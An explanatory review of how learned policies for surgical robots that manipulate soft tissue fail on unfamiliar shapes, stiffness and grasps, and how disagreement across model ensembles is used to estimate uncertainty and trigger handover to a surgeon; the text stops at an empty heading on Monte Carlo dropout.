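# Uncertainty and Model Disagreement in Surgical Robots That Learn to Manipulate Soft Tissue

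## What does a robot that learns to manipulate tissue do, and what can it be uncertain about?

In a surgical robot that learns to manipulate soft tissue, a neural network chooses the movements instead of a surgeon. The network, called a learned policy, maps what the robot observes to the gripper's next movement. These are research systems, tested on foam, chicken and beef at a laboratory bench. A learned policy can work well on tissue that resembles its training data and badly on other tissue, and its output looks much the same in both cases. Researchers therefore want to estimate, while the robot is moving, how far to trust the next movement, and to stop the robot or pass control to a surgeon when that trust is low.

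Retraction means moving tissue aside to reach what lies beneath. For example, a thin flap may lie over a kidney with one edge fixed to the organ, and a gripper must fold it back to one side. *DeformerNet* (Thach, Cho and colleagues, 2023) tests a mock version of this task in simulation. The operator only had to specify a plane that the flap must clear, and a program worked out the goal shape. It fitted a second plane to the flap, found the smallest rotation that would align the two planes, and applied that rotation to every point still on the wrong side. If the flap still crossed the operator's plane when the robot had finished, the program shifted the target a little and the robot tried again. In simulation, the robot cleared the tissue for 95 of 100 randomly oriented planes. A physical robot succeeded in all 15 trials, but these used only three planes and a sheet of foam fixed to a table,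 so they are weak evidence about tissue in a body.

One reason to use a learned network is that soft tissue is hard to model. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid object, but a flap can bend anywhere, so no short list of numbers can describe its shape exactly. A physical model of the flap needs many parameters and a lot of computation. Thach and colleagues compared their network with a standard planner that searches through simulated movements of the object. For ten goal shapes of one soft box, the planner took 25 minutes per goal on average and almost two hours at worst. The network needs only a single pass, which takes negligible time, and it can correct itself after each movement.

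### From camera image to movement

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran this kind of policy on real animal tissue. Their robot was the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a surgical robot adapted for laboratory research. The dVRK has patient-side arms, which hold the instruments, and surgeon-side manipulators, with which a person can drive those arms by teleoperation. That makes it convenient for studying handover, the passing of control between robot and human: the network can command the same arm that a person takes over a moment later. (In the 2023 work the dVRK existed only in simulation. The physical robot there was a Baxter, a general research robot, with a laparoscopic tool on its arm.)

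Each cycle begins with an image from a depth camera, which records colour and distance at every pixel. A general-purpose image network, the Segment Anything Model, picks out the pixels that belong to the tissue. A pixel at image position $(u, v)$ with depth $d$ then becomes the 3D point

$$x = d\,K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top,$$

where the matrix $K$ holds the camera's focal lengths and image centre. All these points together form a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surface of the tissue. The policy takes the current cloud, a second cloud that describes the goal shape, and the grasp point, and computes a movement. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats.

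It ends when the policy asks for almost no further movement. Thompson and colleagues stopped a run once the length of the predicted translation fell below 0.001. A gripper that has stopped has not necessarily reached the goal, however, so they compared the final shape with the goal shape afterwards. Thach and colleagues measured the gap with the Chamfer distance, which adds up, for every point in the final cloud $P_f$ and in the goal cloud $P_g$, the squared distance to the nearest point in the other cloud:

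$$d(P_f, P_g) = \sum_{x \in P_f} \min_{y \in P_g} \|x-y\|^2 + \sum_{y \in P_g} \min_{x \in P_f} \|x-y\|^2 .$$

The measure covers only the side of the tissue that faces the camera, and it pairs each point with its nearest neighbour, which may not be the same spot on the tissue. Tracking every particle of the object would give a better measure, but this is possible only in simulation.

Runs are short, so a warning that takes several movements to build up would often come after the run had ended. With one arm, the 2023 policy took 1.6 movements on average in simulation and a little over two on the physical robot.

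### Inside DeformerNet

The policy in both studies is DeformerNet. Written as a function, it is

$$\pi(P_c, P_g, m) = A, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} R & p \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $P_c$ is the current point cloud, $P_g$ the goal cloud and $m$ the grasp point. The output $A$ combines a translation $p$ (how far the gripper should move, and in which direction) with a rotation $R$ (how it should turn).

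A preprocessing step thins each cloud to 1,024 points, spread as evenly as possible over the surface. It then marks the grasp by giving the 50 points of the current cloud nearest to the gripper the value 1 and all others 0. Two encoders, built from convolution layers that work on loose points instead of pixels, each compress one cloud to 256 numbers. The network joins these into one list of 512 and passes it through fully connected layers. For one arm, the network outputs nine numbers. Three are the translation, and a fixed formula turns the other six into a rotation matrix. Earlier work had found this form easier for networks to learn than angles or quaternions.

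The first version, described in *DeformerNet* (2021), did not use the grasp point as an input, and its output was a displacement without a rotation. Thach and colleagues tested the effect of these two additions by removing them. Without the grasp point, the final shapes were clearly further from the goal and the average run took 1.8 movements instead of 1.6. This is expected, because the same gripper movement affects a flap differently depending on where the gripper holds it. The average run took 2.0 movements without the rotation and 2.5 without both.

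The network is trained in simulation and needs no surgeon or demonstrations. The gripper grasps a soft object at a random point and makes a random movement $A$, and the simulator records the movement and the object's shape before and after it. The shape after the movement is treated as the goal, and the network learns to recover $A$ from the two shapes and the grasp point. The training error is the squared error for the translation plus the angle between the predicted and true orientations for the rotation. Thompson and colleagues call this self-supervised training because the robot's own random movements supply the right answers, while Thach and colleagues call the same procedure supervised because every example comes with a right answer.

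The method also needs fairly little training data. Thach and colleagues sampled 300 objects of varying shape and stiffness and deformed each into 10 random shapes. They recorded the object's shape at many moments during each of these 3,000 movements, paired the intermediate shapes with the final one, and drew 20,000 training examples from the pairs. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on ten times as many samples. In a small test with one box and ten goals, that policy reached the goal much less often than their method did.

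Because the training data is generated this way, every goal is a shape that the gripper produced from the same grasp by moving to one new pose. The training set contains no impossible goals and no grasps labeled as unsuitable. The model outputs nine numbers for any input point clouds, and none of them indicates whether the answer is a guess.

### Autonomy in the operating room

Surgical robots already in hospitals work very differently. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale of autonomy, and most later writing uses some version of it. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version that begins at Level 1 to classify the 49 surgical robots they found in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance records for 2015 to 2023.

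| Level | Who does what | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | Level not used |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control; the robot guides or assists | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs a task that the surgeon starts and can interrupt | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a plan; the surgeon selects or approves it | 3 (6%) |
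| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation | 0 |

The labels in the table vary between sources. The commercial da Vinci, which moves only as the surgeon moves the controls, is Level 0 by the 2017 definitions but Level 1 in the FDA count, so Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, can put most commercial systems at Level 0 without contradicting the 86%. Under either numbering, the surgeon controls most of these machines throughout. *Surgery 4.0* classes robotic bone milling as Level 4, while Lee and colleagues class it as Level 3.

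The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. None of them folds a flap into a goal shape. FDA documents reported machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, for functions such as camera control, 3D measurement and lining up the robot with the patient. DeformerNet with a surgeon on call would probably count as Level 2, since a person sets the goal and the robot performs one task, but no such product is on the list.

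The count ends in December 2023, and there seems to be no newer one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) still relied on it in August 2026. That review covered 220 studies of learning methods for surgical robots and found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living person. Most of the evidence came from simulation. The finding does not strictly cover DeformerNet, which is not a reinforcement-learning policy, but DeformerNet's trials have gone only as far as tissue on a bench.

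Retraction is nevertheless a plausible place to start. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's laparoscopic robots as largely teleoperated, and names controlled organ retraction among the simple subtasks on which developers could earn surgeons' trust. Alan Kuntz co-wrote both that paper and the 2023 and 2025 studies of DeformerNet, so this is partly a research group's view of its own prospects.

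### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of error

A predicted movement can be wrong because the model has not learned enough or because the observation contains too little information, and these problems have different remedies.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Suppose the training set contains only box-shaped pieces of tissue and the gripper now holds a thin flap with a curled edge. Many different networks would fit the boxes equally well but give different movements for the flap, which is why researchers train several networks, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. Adding curled flaps to the simulation would narrow the range of movements.

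Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. For example, a flap of tissue may be stuck to the organ beneath it along a seam that the camera cannot see. The stuck flap can then give the same point cloud as a loose one, even though the loose flap needs to be lifted and the stuck one needs a surgeon to cut it free. More point clouds from that camera would not distinguish the two, but a force sensor might, because the stuck flap resists being lifted. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric therefore depends on the robot's sensors, and DeformerNet's inputs do not include force, stiffness or the hidden side of the tissue.

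An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the cases the policy was trained on. Thompson and colleagues tested three sorts:

- a grasp at a spot from which the gripper cannot easily bring the tissue to its goal
- a goal that takes different movements in sequence, such as a fold, where the gripper must lift an edge and then lay it down elsewhere
- a piece of tissue whose shape does not match the shapes in training

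Most of these trials failed, but the term describes the input, not the result. Thach and colleagues tested a policy trained on boxes, cylinders and half-ellipsoids on a simulated chicken breast, which was well outside its training set. The policy came about as close to the goal as it did on the familiar shapes.

An alarm based on an uncertainty estimate can go wrong in two ways. In a missed failure (a false negative), the robot fails without raising an alarm. For example, the gripper holds the flap too near its fixed edge, pulls, and stops with the kidney still half covered. In a false alarm (a false positive), the robot stops and calls the surgeon although it would have folded the flap back successfully. The missed-failure rate is the share of missed failures among all runs that would fail, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false alarms among all runs that would succeed. Thompson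 and colleagues point out that false alarms take an expert's attention away from other work, perhaps from another patient.

"Failure" here means only that the tissue does not reach its goal shape. A run that tore the flap but reached the goal would count as a success. False alarms are hard to count outside the laboratory, because once a surgeon takes over, nobody can observe what the robot would have done. On excised tissue, an experimenter can let the robot continue after the alarm. Thompson and colleagues show one such run, in which the robot missed the goal, so the alarm was correct.

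## Why do differences in tissue shape and stiffness make a learned policy fail?

A policy trained in simulation has been trained only on the objects that the simulator produced. Real tissue differs from them in shape, thickness, stiffness and what holds it in place. These properties vary between patients and can change during an operation. *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that neighbouring organs and instruments hold soft tissue in place inside the body, and that pulling and cutting can change these connections. For example, a robot may pull a flap aside several times without trouble before the surgeon cuts a band of tissue behind it. The flap may look almost the same afterwards, but the same pull now moves it much further.

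Disease can make an organ several times stiffer. Doctors measure stiffness from outside the body with elastography, which sends a vibration through the organ and measures how fast it travels, since vibrations travel faster through stiffer tissue. A healthy liver typically measures about 5 kilopascals (kPa) and a cirrhotic (badly scarred) one more than about 12 kPa, with readings up to 75 kPa, the limit of the usual instrument. A healthy spleen measures roughly 15 to 20 kPa, and high pressure in the portal vein can raise this above 50 kPa. These clinical values are approximate and come from very small vibrations. A gripper stretches tissue much further, and most soft tissue stiffens as it stretches, so the values give only a sense of how much patients differ.

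The resistance that a gripper meets also depends on the shape of the piece. For a straight strip with stiffness $E$, cross-section $A$ and length $L$, the force per unit of stretch is

$$k = \frac{EA}{L}.$$

A strip 5 cm long, 5 cm wide and 2 cm thick has a spring constant of 100 newtons per metre (N/m) if $E$ is 5 kPa, and 300 N/m if $E$ is 15 kPa. A strip of the softer tissue a third as long would also have a spring constant of 300 N/m.

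### Two springs that look alike

Suppose a surgeon wants the robot to move one point on the tissue by 5 mm. This target point lies between the gripper and an anchor, the place where the tissue joins the organ. We can treat the tissue on either side of the target as a spring, with constant $k_g$ on the gripper's side and $k_a$ on the anchor's side. If the gripper travels a distance $x_g$ and the target comes to rest after moving $x_t$, both springs pull on the target equally hard:

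$$k_g (x_g - x_t) = k_a x_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_g = \left(1 + \frac{k_a}{k_g}\right) x_t, \qquad F = k_a x_t .$$

| Gripper spring | Anchor spring | Gripper travel for 5 mm at the target | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 100 N/m | 10 mm | 0.5 N |
| 100 N/m | 300 N/m | 20 mm | 1.5 N |
| 300 N/m | 300 N/m | 10 mm | 1.5 N |

All three pieces of tissue can have exactly the same shape before the robot pulls, so a single point cloud does not reveal which row of the table applies. (Soft tissue that hangs freely sags more than stiff tissue, which gives a small clue, but tissue that rests on an organ hardly sags at all.)

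In the last row, both springs are three times as stiff. The gripper still travels 10 mm, but the force triples. Uniformly stiffer tissue would therefore not make a policy miss its goal shape, as long as the tissue's weight is negligible. The policy would make the same movement but pull three times as hard, and neither the point cloud nor the final shape would show the extra force. Uneven stiffness, such as a scarred attachment on otherwise soft tissue, does change the required movement.

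A policy that corrects itself after each movement can recover from some of these errors. Suppose a policy has learned from evenly soft tissue to move the gripper twice as far as the target has to go, and the target is 5 mm from its goal. On the tissue with the stiff anchor, the first 10 mm movement shifts the target by only 2.5 mm. The next movement is 5 mm and shifts it by 1.25 mm. The remaining error halves each time, so after four movements the target is within half a millimetre of its goal. If the surgeon has cut through the anchor, however, the target moves the full 10 mm and ends up 5 mm too far. The policy then pulls it back 10 mm to where it started, and the target keeps swinging back and forth. A real network uses the whole visible shape instead of a fixed rule, but it can misjudge the tissue's response in the same way.

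The example assumes that the goal specifies only the target point, but DeformerNet receives a complete goal shape, which includes the tissue next to the gripper. In a goal shape recorded on the tissue with the stiff anchor, that tissue lies 20 mm from where it started, so the goal shows how far the gripper must move. To record their goals, Thompson and colleagues had a person move the tissue into the desired shape by teleoperation, then reset the tissue and let the robot try. The bench trials are easier than surgery in this respect, because no one has recorded a goal shape for the patient's flap before an operation. A program that computes the goal from a plane, as in the kidney task, has to estimate how the tissue will deform.

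### Familiar and unfamiliar cases on real tissue

Thompson and colleagues trained their networks on 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box, then used them on animal tissue without further training. The robot succeeded in all 20 familiar trials, for which the researchers chose good grasp points on chicken muscle and set goals that needed only a local movement. It succeeded in one of the 15 out-of-distribution trials. These samples are small, but chance does not explain the difference, since the exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rate lie above 83% for the familiar trials and below 32% for the others.

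Even the "familiar" chicken muscle differs from a simulated box. Researchers call the loss of performance between a simulator and the physical world the simulation-to-reality gap. Thompson and colleagues expected this gap to be especially hard to overcome for the deformations common in surgery. The 20 successes suggest that the gap alone did not make the policy fail. It failed when one of three other things also went wrong.

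A poor grasp point can make the policy fail. If the gripper holds the tissue far from the target, more soft tissue lies between them and the gripper spring is weaker. If that spring's stiffness is 50 N/m instead of 100 N/m, and the anchor spring's is 100 N/m, the gripper has to travel 15 mm instead of 10 mm to move the target the same distance. If the gripper holds the tissue on the wrong side of the anchor, pulling may not move the target at all. DeformerNet has no way to request a better grasp.

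**A policy can fail when the goal needs several moves in sequence.** The network learned only from pairs of shapes that a single movement connects, and it does not plan a route. For a fold, the most direct movement towards the final pose may drag the edge across the tissue beneath it. The policy could therefore fail even if every shape along the way looked familiar.

When a tissue's shape is unfamiliar, the network has to extrapolate from the shapes in its training data. The only success among the 15 trials involved an unfamiliar shape. Thach and colleagues' policy did well on a simulated chicken breast, but they had trained it on several kinds of shape instead of only boxes. The more varied training may explain part of the difference, although a simulated chicken breast is also an easier test than a real one.

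None of these trials varied stiffness separately. Thompson and colleagues say learned policies fail because of variation in both geometry and stiffness, but their experiment provides evidence only for geometry, along with grasps and goals. Their later alarm trials included beef, which probably differs from chicken in shape and appearance as well as stiffness. Isolating the effect of stiffness would require pieces of the same shape, perhaps cast from silicone, with anchors of different strengths.

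### Varying the simulated tissue

The simplest remedy is to train on more varied objects, as Thach and colleagues did when they sampled both shape and stiffness. This helps most when the network's inputs show which kind of object is present. If they don't, a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the possible answers. For example, if moving the target 5 mm takes 10 mm of gripper travel with the soft anchor and 20 mm with the stiff one, a network trained on equal numbers of each with identical inputs will output 15 mm. That moves the target 7.5 mm with the soft anchor and 3.75 mm with the stiff one.

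Neither result is correct, but this average is a good starting point for a policy that corrects its errors. With the stiff anchor, the target is about 0.3 mm from its goal after two movements. With the soft anchor, the target overshoots by 2.5 mm, then returns to the same accuracy after four movements. Varied training can therefore make a policy more robust even when it can't observe stiffness, but the robot stretches some tissue further than necessary before it corrects the error.

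Varied training also covers only the differences that the simulator can represent. He and colleagues explain that the common mass-spring model, which represents tissue as a mesh of masses and springs, becomes inaccurate for large deformations. Finite-element models divide the tissue into small solid pieces and can be more accurate, but their results depend on the mesh, the material properties and the assumed attachments. Sampling a wider range of stiffness will not add adhesions (scar tissue that joins two organs) to a simulator that lacks them.

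The robot also contributes to the gap. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, argue that the ageing cable drives of the dVRK flex slightly, have some slack, and respond differently depending on their previous movement. The arm may therefore travel 9 mm when the policy commands 10 mm. In a camera image, this shortfall looks much like stiffer tissue than expected. To avoid these problems, their platform uses stiffer industrial arms.

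### Correcting the model during the movement

A single point cloud does not show how stiff the tissue is, but the tissue's response to a movement gives information about it. If the gripper has moved 10 mm and the target 2.5 mm, the anchor spring must be three times as stiff as the gripper spring. Adaptive control uses this information, but DeformerNet does not, because its inputs do not include earlier shapes or movements.

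Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, built a controller that pulls tissue aside until a hidden region comes into view. It keeps an estimate $\hat J$ of the deformation Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the tissue's visible outline for each small change in the gripper's position and orientation. After a gripper movement $\delta q$, the controller compares the predicted change in the outline with the observed change $\delta w$ and corrects the estimate:

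$$e = \hat J\,\delta q - \delta w, \qquad \hat J_{\text{new}} = \hat J - \lambda\, e\, \delta q^\top ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. In the spring example, $\hat J$ is a single number, the target's movement per millimetre of gripper travel. It starts at 0.5. After the 10 mm movement, the controller has predicted 5 mm and observed 2.5 mm, so $e$ is 2.5 mm. With $\lambda = 0.01$ per square millimetre, the new estimate is $0.5 - 0.01 \times 2.5 \times 10 = 0.25$, which is exactly right. A controller that then divided the remaining 2.5 mm by 0.25 would move another 10 mm and reach the goal on its second movement.

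Describing a real outline takes many numbers, and a gripper can move and turn in six ways, so one movement is never enough to determine the whole matrix. The starting estimate therefore matters, and Liu and colleagues obtain a reasonable one from a neural network trained on simulated sheets with random wavy edges. The controller then adapts this estimate to the tissue it is handling. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on excised tissue without retraining, and report that it can complete a retraction from the choice of grasp to full exposure. The Jacobian is a linear approximation, however, and holds only for small changes. According to He and colleagues, it works well when the instruments move slowly. A sudden cut would make the current estimate wrong until further movements corrected it.

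The same network also estimates the largest force on the gripped tissue, and the controller adds a penalty when this estimate exceeds a safe limit. However, the network's inputs are the tissue's initial outline, the gripper's pose and the grasp position, and do not include stiffness. If two flaps match on these inputs but one is three times as stiff, the network gives the same force estimate for both, so the penalty cannot protect unusually stiff tissue.

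Both groups also address poor grasp points, one of the three kinds of failure, before the robot starts to pull. Liu and colleagues search for the grasp and movement that should expose the most while keeping the estimated force within the limit. In simulation, He and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a grasp will succeed, and their system chooses another grasp if the predicted success rate is below 0.8.

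### Probing the tissue

Sometimes the robot cannot learn enough about the tissue from the movements the task requires, and has to make an extra one. *CADeT* (Hu, Jones and Valdastri, 2026) studies a robot that pulls on one organ to move another beneath it, such as pulling on the stomach to move the pancreas. The pancreas may stay still for two reasons that call for different actions, as the following table shows.

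| Condition | Organ in the gripper | Organ beneath |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | Moves normally | Follows |
| Detached | Moves normally | Stays still |
| Blocked by other anatomy | Moves less than normal | Stays still |

If the organs are detached, further pulling achieves nothing. If something blocks the lower organ, further pulling may squeeze it. A camera can distinguish these cases only by how far the upper organ moves, and this difference shrinks when the robot makes smaller movements. Hu and colleagues express this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily observations can separate two hypotheses. In their model it is

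$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda_b)^2\, \|\mu(u)\|^2 ,$$

where $\mu(u)$ is the upper organ's normal response to a movement $u$, in units of the measurement noise, and $\lambda_b$ is the fraction of that response that remains when the lower organ is blocked. They set this fraction to 0.4. As the controller settles and $u$ approaches zero, $D$ also approaches zero, so waiting and watching will never settle the question.

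CADeT therefore keeps a probability for each of the three conditions and updates it after every movement. If the probabilities remain too evenly spread, the robot makes a probing movement of up to 5 mm, roughly at right angles to the task's direction to disturb the task as little as possible. The program compares 12 candidate directions and picks the one where the predicted responses under the three conditions differ most.

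In 150 simulated trials, the full method identified the condition correctly in 149. Without the extra probes, it misclassified 92% of the blocked cases as detached. Choosing probing directions at random gave 94% accuracy but took 15.5 extra probes on average instead of 6.7. On the dVRK, with artificial and excised pig tissue, CADeT identified the condition in all 12 cases. Every trial began with ten further probes that measured the normal response. In the blocked cases, the experimenters ensured that these came before the blockage, which no one could guarantee in surgery.

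Some goals remain unreachable even when the diagnosis is correct. In four of the 12 physical cases, chosen to test this limit, the tissue ended 16.5 to 34.1 mm from its goal because the grasp or an obstacle prevented the remaining movement.

CADeT also does not measure the tissue's absolute stiffness. In the spring example, if both springs become three times as stiff, each probe produces the same image as before, so no method that relies on a camera alone could determine absolute stiffness from the pull and the resulting movement. Only a force measurement would distinguish the stiffer springs from the original ones. Hu and colleagues neither measure nor limit force, and they state that their method gives no formal guarantee of tissue safety.

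### Bowel retraction from phantom to live pig

*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dresden, tested how well a policy trained on artificial tissue works on real tissue. The robot assists with bowel surgery. The surgeon points at a spot on the bowel with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there, waits for the surgeon to take hold of it elsewhere, and pulls until the segment between them is straight. The policy learned from 120 human demonstrations on a phantom (an artificial model of the abdomen) and uses only the two images from a stereo endoscope. Two medical students and a surgical resident judged the last image of each run without knowing which policy had produced it, and the majority decided.

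| Setting | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Phantom, conditions as in training | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Phantom, altered conditions | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| New camera angles, after training on 50 more demonstrations | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Excised pig bowel, no retraining | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Live pig | No success rate reported |

The altered conditions were new grasp locations, dim light, artificial fat that hid part of the bowel, and a slightly different camera angle. Each had five runs. The drop from 17 to 13 successes is small enough to be due to chance. In two of the three failures on excised bowel, the robot grasped two loops at once but still completed the retraction.

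These results look far better than 1 success in 15, but they come from a different task. DeformerNet has to match a particular shape and usually makes only one or two movements. The Dresden policy runs 27 times per second and was trained to keep pulling until the bowel looks straight. It does not need to predict whether that will take 10 mm or 20 mm, so differences in stiffness matter less. The excised bowel in the phantom also did not have all the attachments it has in a living animal.

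There is less evidence from live animals. Mazza and colleagues show two successful runs in a live pig and explain that the policy's lack of depth information clearly contributed to failed grasps in other attempts. Those failures came at least partly from perception, before the stiffness of the bowel could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the same group's platform as validated on phantom, excised and live tissue, but they compared the precision and smoothness of the instrument's motion across the three settings, and the only policy success rate they give is 17 of 20. They also found that in living tissue the instrument strayed further from its pivot point at the incision, though by less than a millimetre, because the body wall gave way and pressed against it.

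*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) does report a success count for live animals, though for a different operation. A learned policy removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, with one attempt per animal, all on the same day. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before any command from the policy had reached the tissue, so that run provides no evidence about how the policy handles an unfamiliar animal.

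## How can several models' answers be turned into a measure of uncertainty?

DeformerNet's output does not include a measure of uncertainty, so Thompson and colleagues trained an ensemble of five copies and used the spread of their outputs to estimate it. They trained all five on the same simulated examples and varied only the random starting weights.

### Why networks with the same training data disagree

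Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the training examples. It does not directly constrain the outputs for other inputs, and many functions fit the same examples. For instance, the functions

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

give identical answers at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. Between those points they stay close, and at $x = 1.5$ they differ by only 0.19. Outside the range they separate quickly, by 3 at $x = 3$ and by 12 at $x = 4$. Neural networks usually diverge less violently than polynomials, but for the same reason.

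Different starting weights are enough to produce different functions because a neural network's training error has many low regions, called basins. In ordinary linear regression, the training error has a single lowest point, and every starting point leads there. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) explains that networks that start from different weights and process the examples in a different order reliably end up in different basins.

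Two networks with different weights can behave identically, since swapping two internal units changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 small photographs and counted how often two networks chose different labels for the same image. Snapshots of one network saved at different points in training mostly chose the same labels. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more often, although they were about equally accurate.

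Differences between an ensemble's members are a useful measure of uncertainty only if the members differ more on unfamiliar inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) tested this by training networks on handwritten digits and then showing them letters. The networks' combined prediction was much less confident for letters than for digits. Among the letters, the networks agreed most on I, which looks like the digit 1.

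*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a surgical simulator, using several camera-based policies trained on about 100 demonstrations of needle insertion. Disagreement rose sharply when the camera was moved to an angle that the demonstrations did not include. It often stayed low when the suturing pad was moved, because the new images resembled starting positions from the demonstrations. When the needle fell at step 8, the detector did not respond until step 30, perhaps because the pad and the instrument hid most of the needle. The detector used the highest value from 12 runs, so the delay in a single run could be longer.

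The members will not necessarily diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers try to increase the variety by bootstrapping, which gives each member a new training set drawn at random from the original, with repeats allowed. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue that this adds no uncertainty beyond what the data already contains. If the right answer in every training example were 10 mm, every resampled set would also contain only 10 mm answers, and all the members might output 10 mm everywhere. They propose adding a second network, with fixed random weights, to each member. Training makes the sum of the two networks fit the data, but the fixed networks still differ from member to member away from the data.

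Bootstrapping also wastes data, because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the original examples. For DeformerNet, that would be about 7,300 of 11,566. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, so they recommend training every member on all the data. They use five members by default, as the DeformerNet ensemble does. On a large image-recognition task, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but doubling the ensemble to ten lowered it only to 18.7%.

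### The average movement and its spread

Each DeformerNet member outputs a translation $\hat p_i$ and a rotation $\hat R_i$. The robot can carry out only one movement, so Thompson and colleagues average the outputs and then measure the spread around the average. For $N$ members, the mean translation and the positional variance are

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat p_1 + \dots + \hat p_N}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{d_1^2 + \dots + d_N^2}{N},$$

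where $d_i$ is the distance between member $i$'s translation and the mean.

Suppose that five members all want to move the gripper in the same direction, by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm. The mean is 10 mm. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is $10/5 = 2$ square millimetres, and a typical member lies about 1.4 mm from the mean. (Statisticians often divide by $N-1$ instead, which would give 2.5. With a fixed number of members, this only rescales the measure.)

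The variance also depends on the length of the movement. If the members proposed 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 mm, they would disagree by the same percentages, but the variance would be only 0.5 square millimetres. The variance may therefore fall near the goal only because the remaining movements are short.

Rotations are harder to average. The mean of a 350° turn and a 10° turn about the same axis should be no turn at all, but the mean of the two numbers is 180°. Thompson and colleagues therefore average the rotation matrices entry by entry:

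$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat R_i .$$

The result is usually not a rotation. For turns of 10°, 20° and 30° about one axis, $S$ turns the gripper by 20° but also shrinks lengths across the axis by about 1%. Singular value decomposition separates the turning from the shrinking. It writes the matrix as $S = U D V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and $D$ contains only stretching factors. Leaving out $D$ gives the mean rotation:

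$$\hat R = U V^\top .$$

In the example this is exactly 20°. If the members disagree widely, the formula can produce a mirror image instead of a rotation, as it does for half-turns about three perpendicular axes. The usual fix is to reverse the sign of one column of $U$ before multiplying.

The distance between two rotations is the smallest angle that turns one into the other, called the geodesic distance. The transpose of a rotation matrix undoes the rotation, so $\hat R_i^\top \hat R$ is the turn that leads from member $i$'s answer to the mean. The trace of a rotation matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is $1 + 2\cos\theta$ for a turn of $\theta$. The average distance from the mean rotation is therefore

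$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat R_i^\top \hat R) - 1}{2}\right).$$

For 10°, 20° and 30°, the distances are 10°, 0° and 10°, with a mean of 6.7°.

The equation in Thompson and colleagues' paper lacks the transpose. Without it, the formula combines the two turns instead of finding the difference between them. The example would give 30°, 40° and 50°, with a mean of 40°. Three members that all output 20° would also score 40° instead of zero. The omission is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the formula into a program would measure how far the policy would turn the gripper, not how much its members disagree.

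This quantity is a mean distance, although the paper calls it a rotational variance. The variance in the example would be 66.7 square degrees. If the members' answers moved twice as far apart, the rotational measure would double, while the positional variance would quadruple. Thompson and colleagues keep the two separate, since adding an angle to a squared length would make little sense. Empleo and colleagues instead calculate the covariance of all the numbers in a predicted action, which include positions, rotation entries and the gripper's opening, and take the largest absolute value. That measure depends on the units, so switching from metres to millimetres would multiply the positional variances by a million unless someone rescaled them first.

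Thompson and colleagues also state that $UV^\top$ minimises the average geodesic distance to the members. This is not true in general, because $UV^\top$ minimises the squared differences between the matrix entries. For turns of 10°, 10° and 40°, it gives 19.9°, with a mean distance of 13.3°, whereas choosing 10° would reduce the mean distance to 10°. The two results differ as a mean differs from a median, and the difference matters little when the members nearly agree.

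### Monte Carlo dropout

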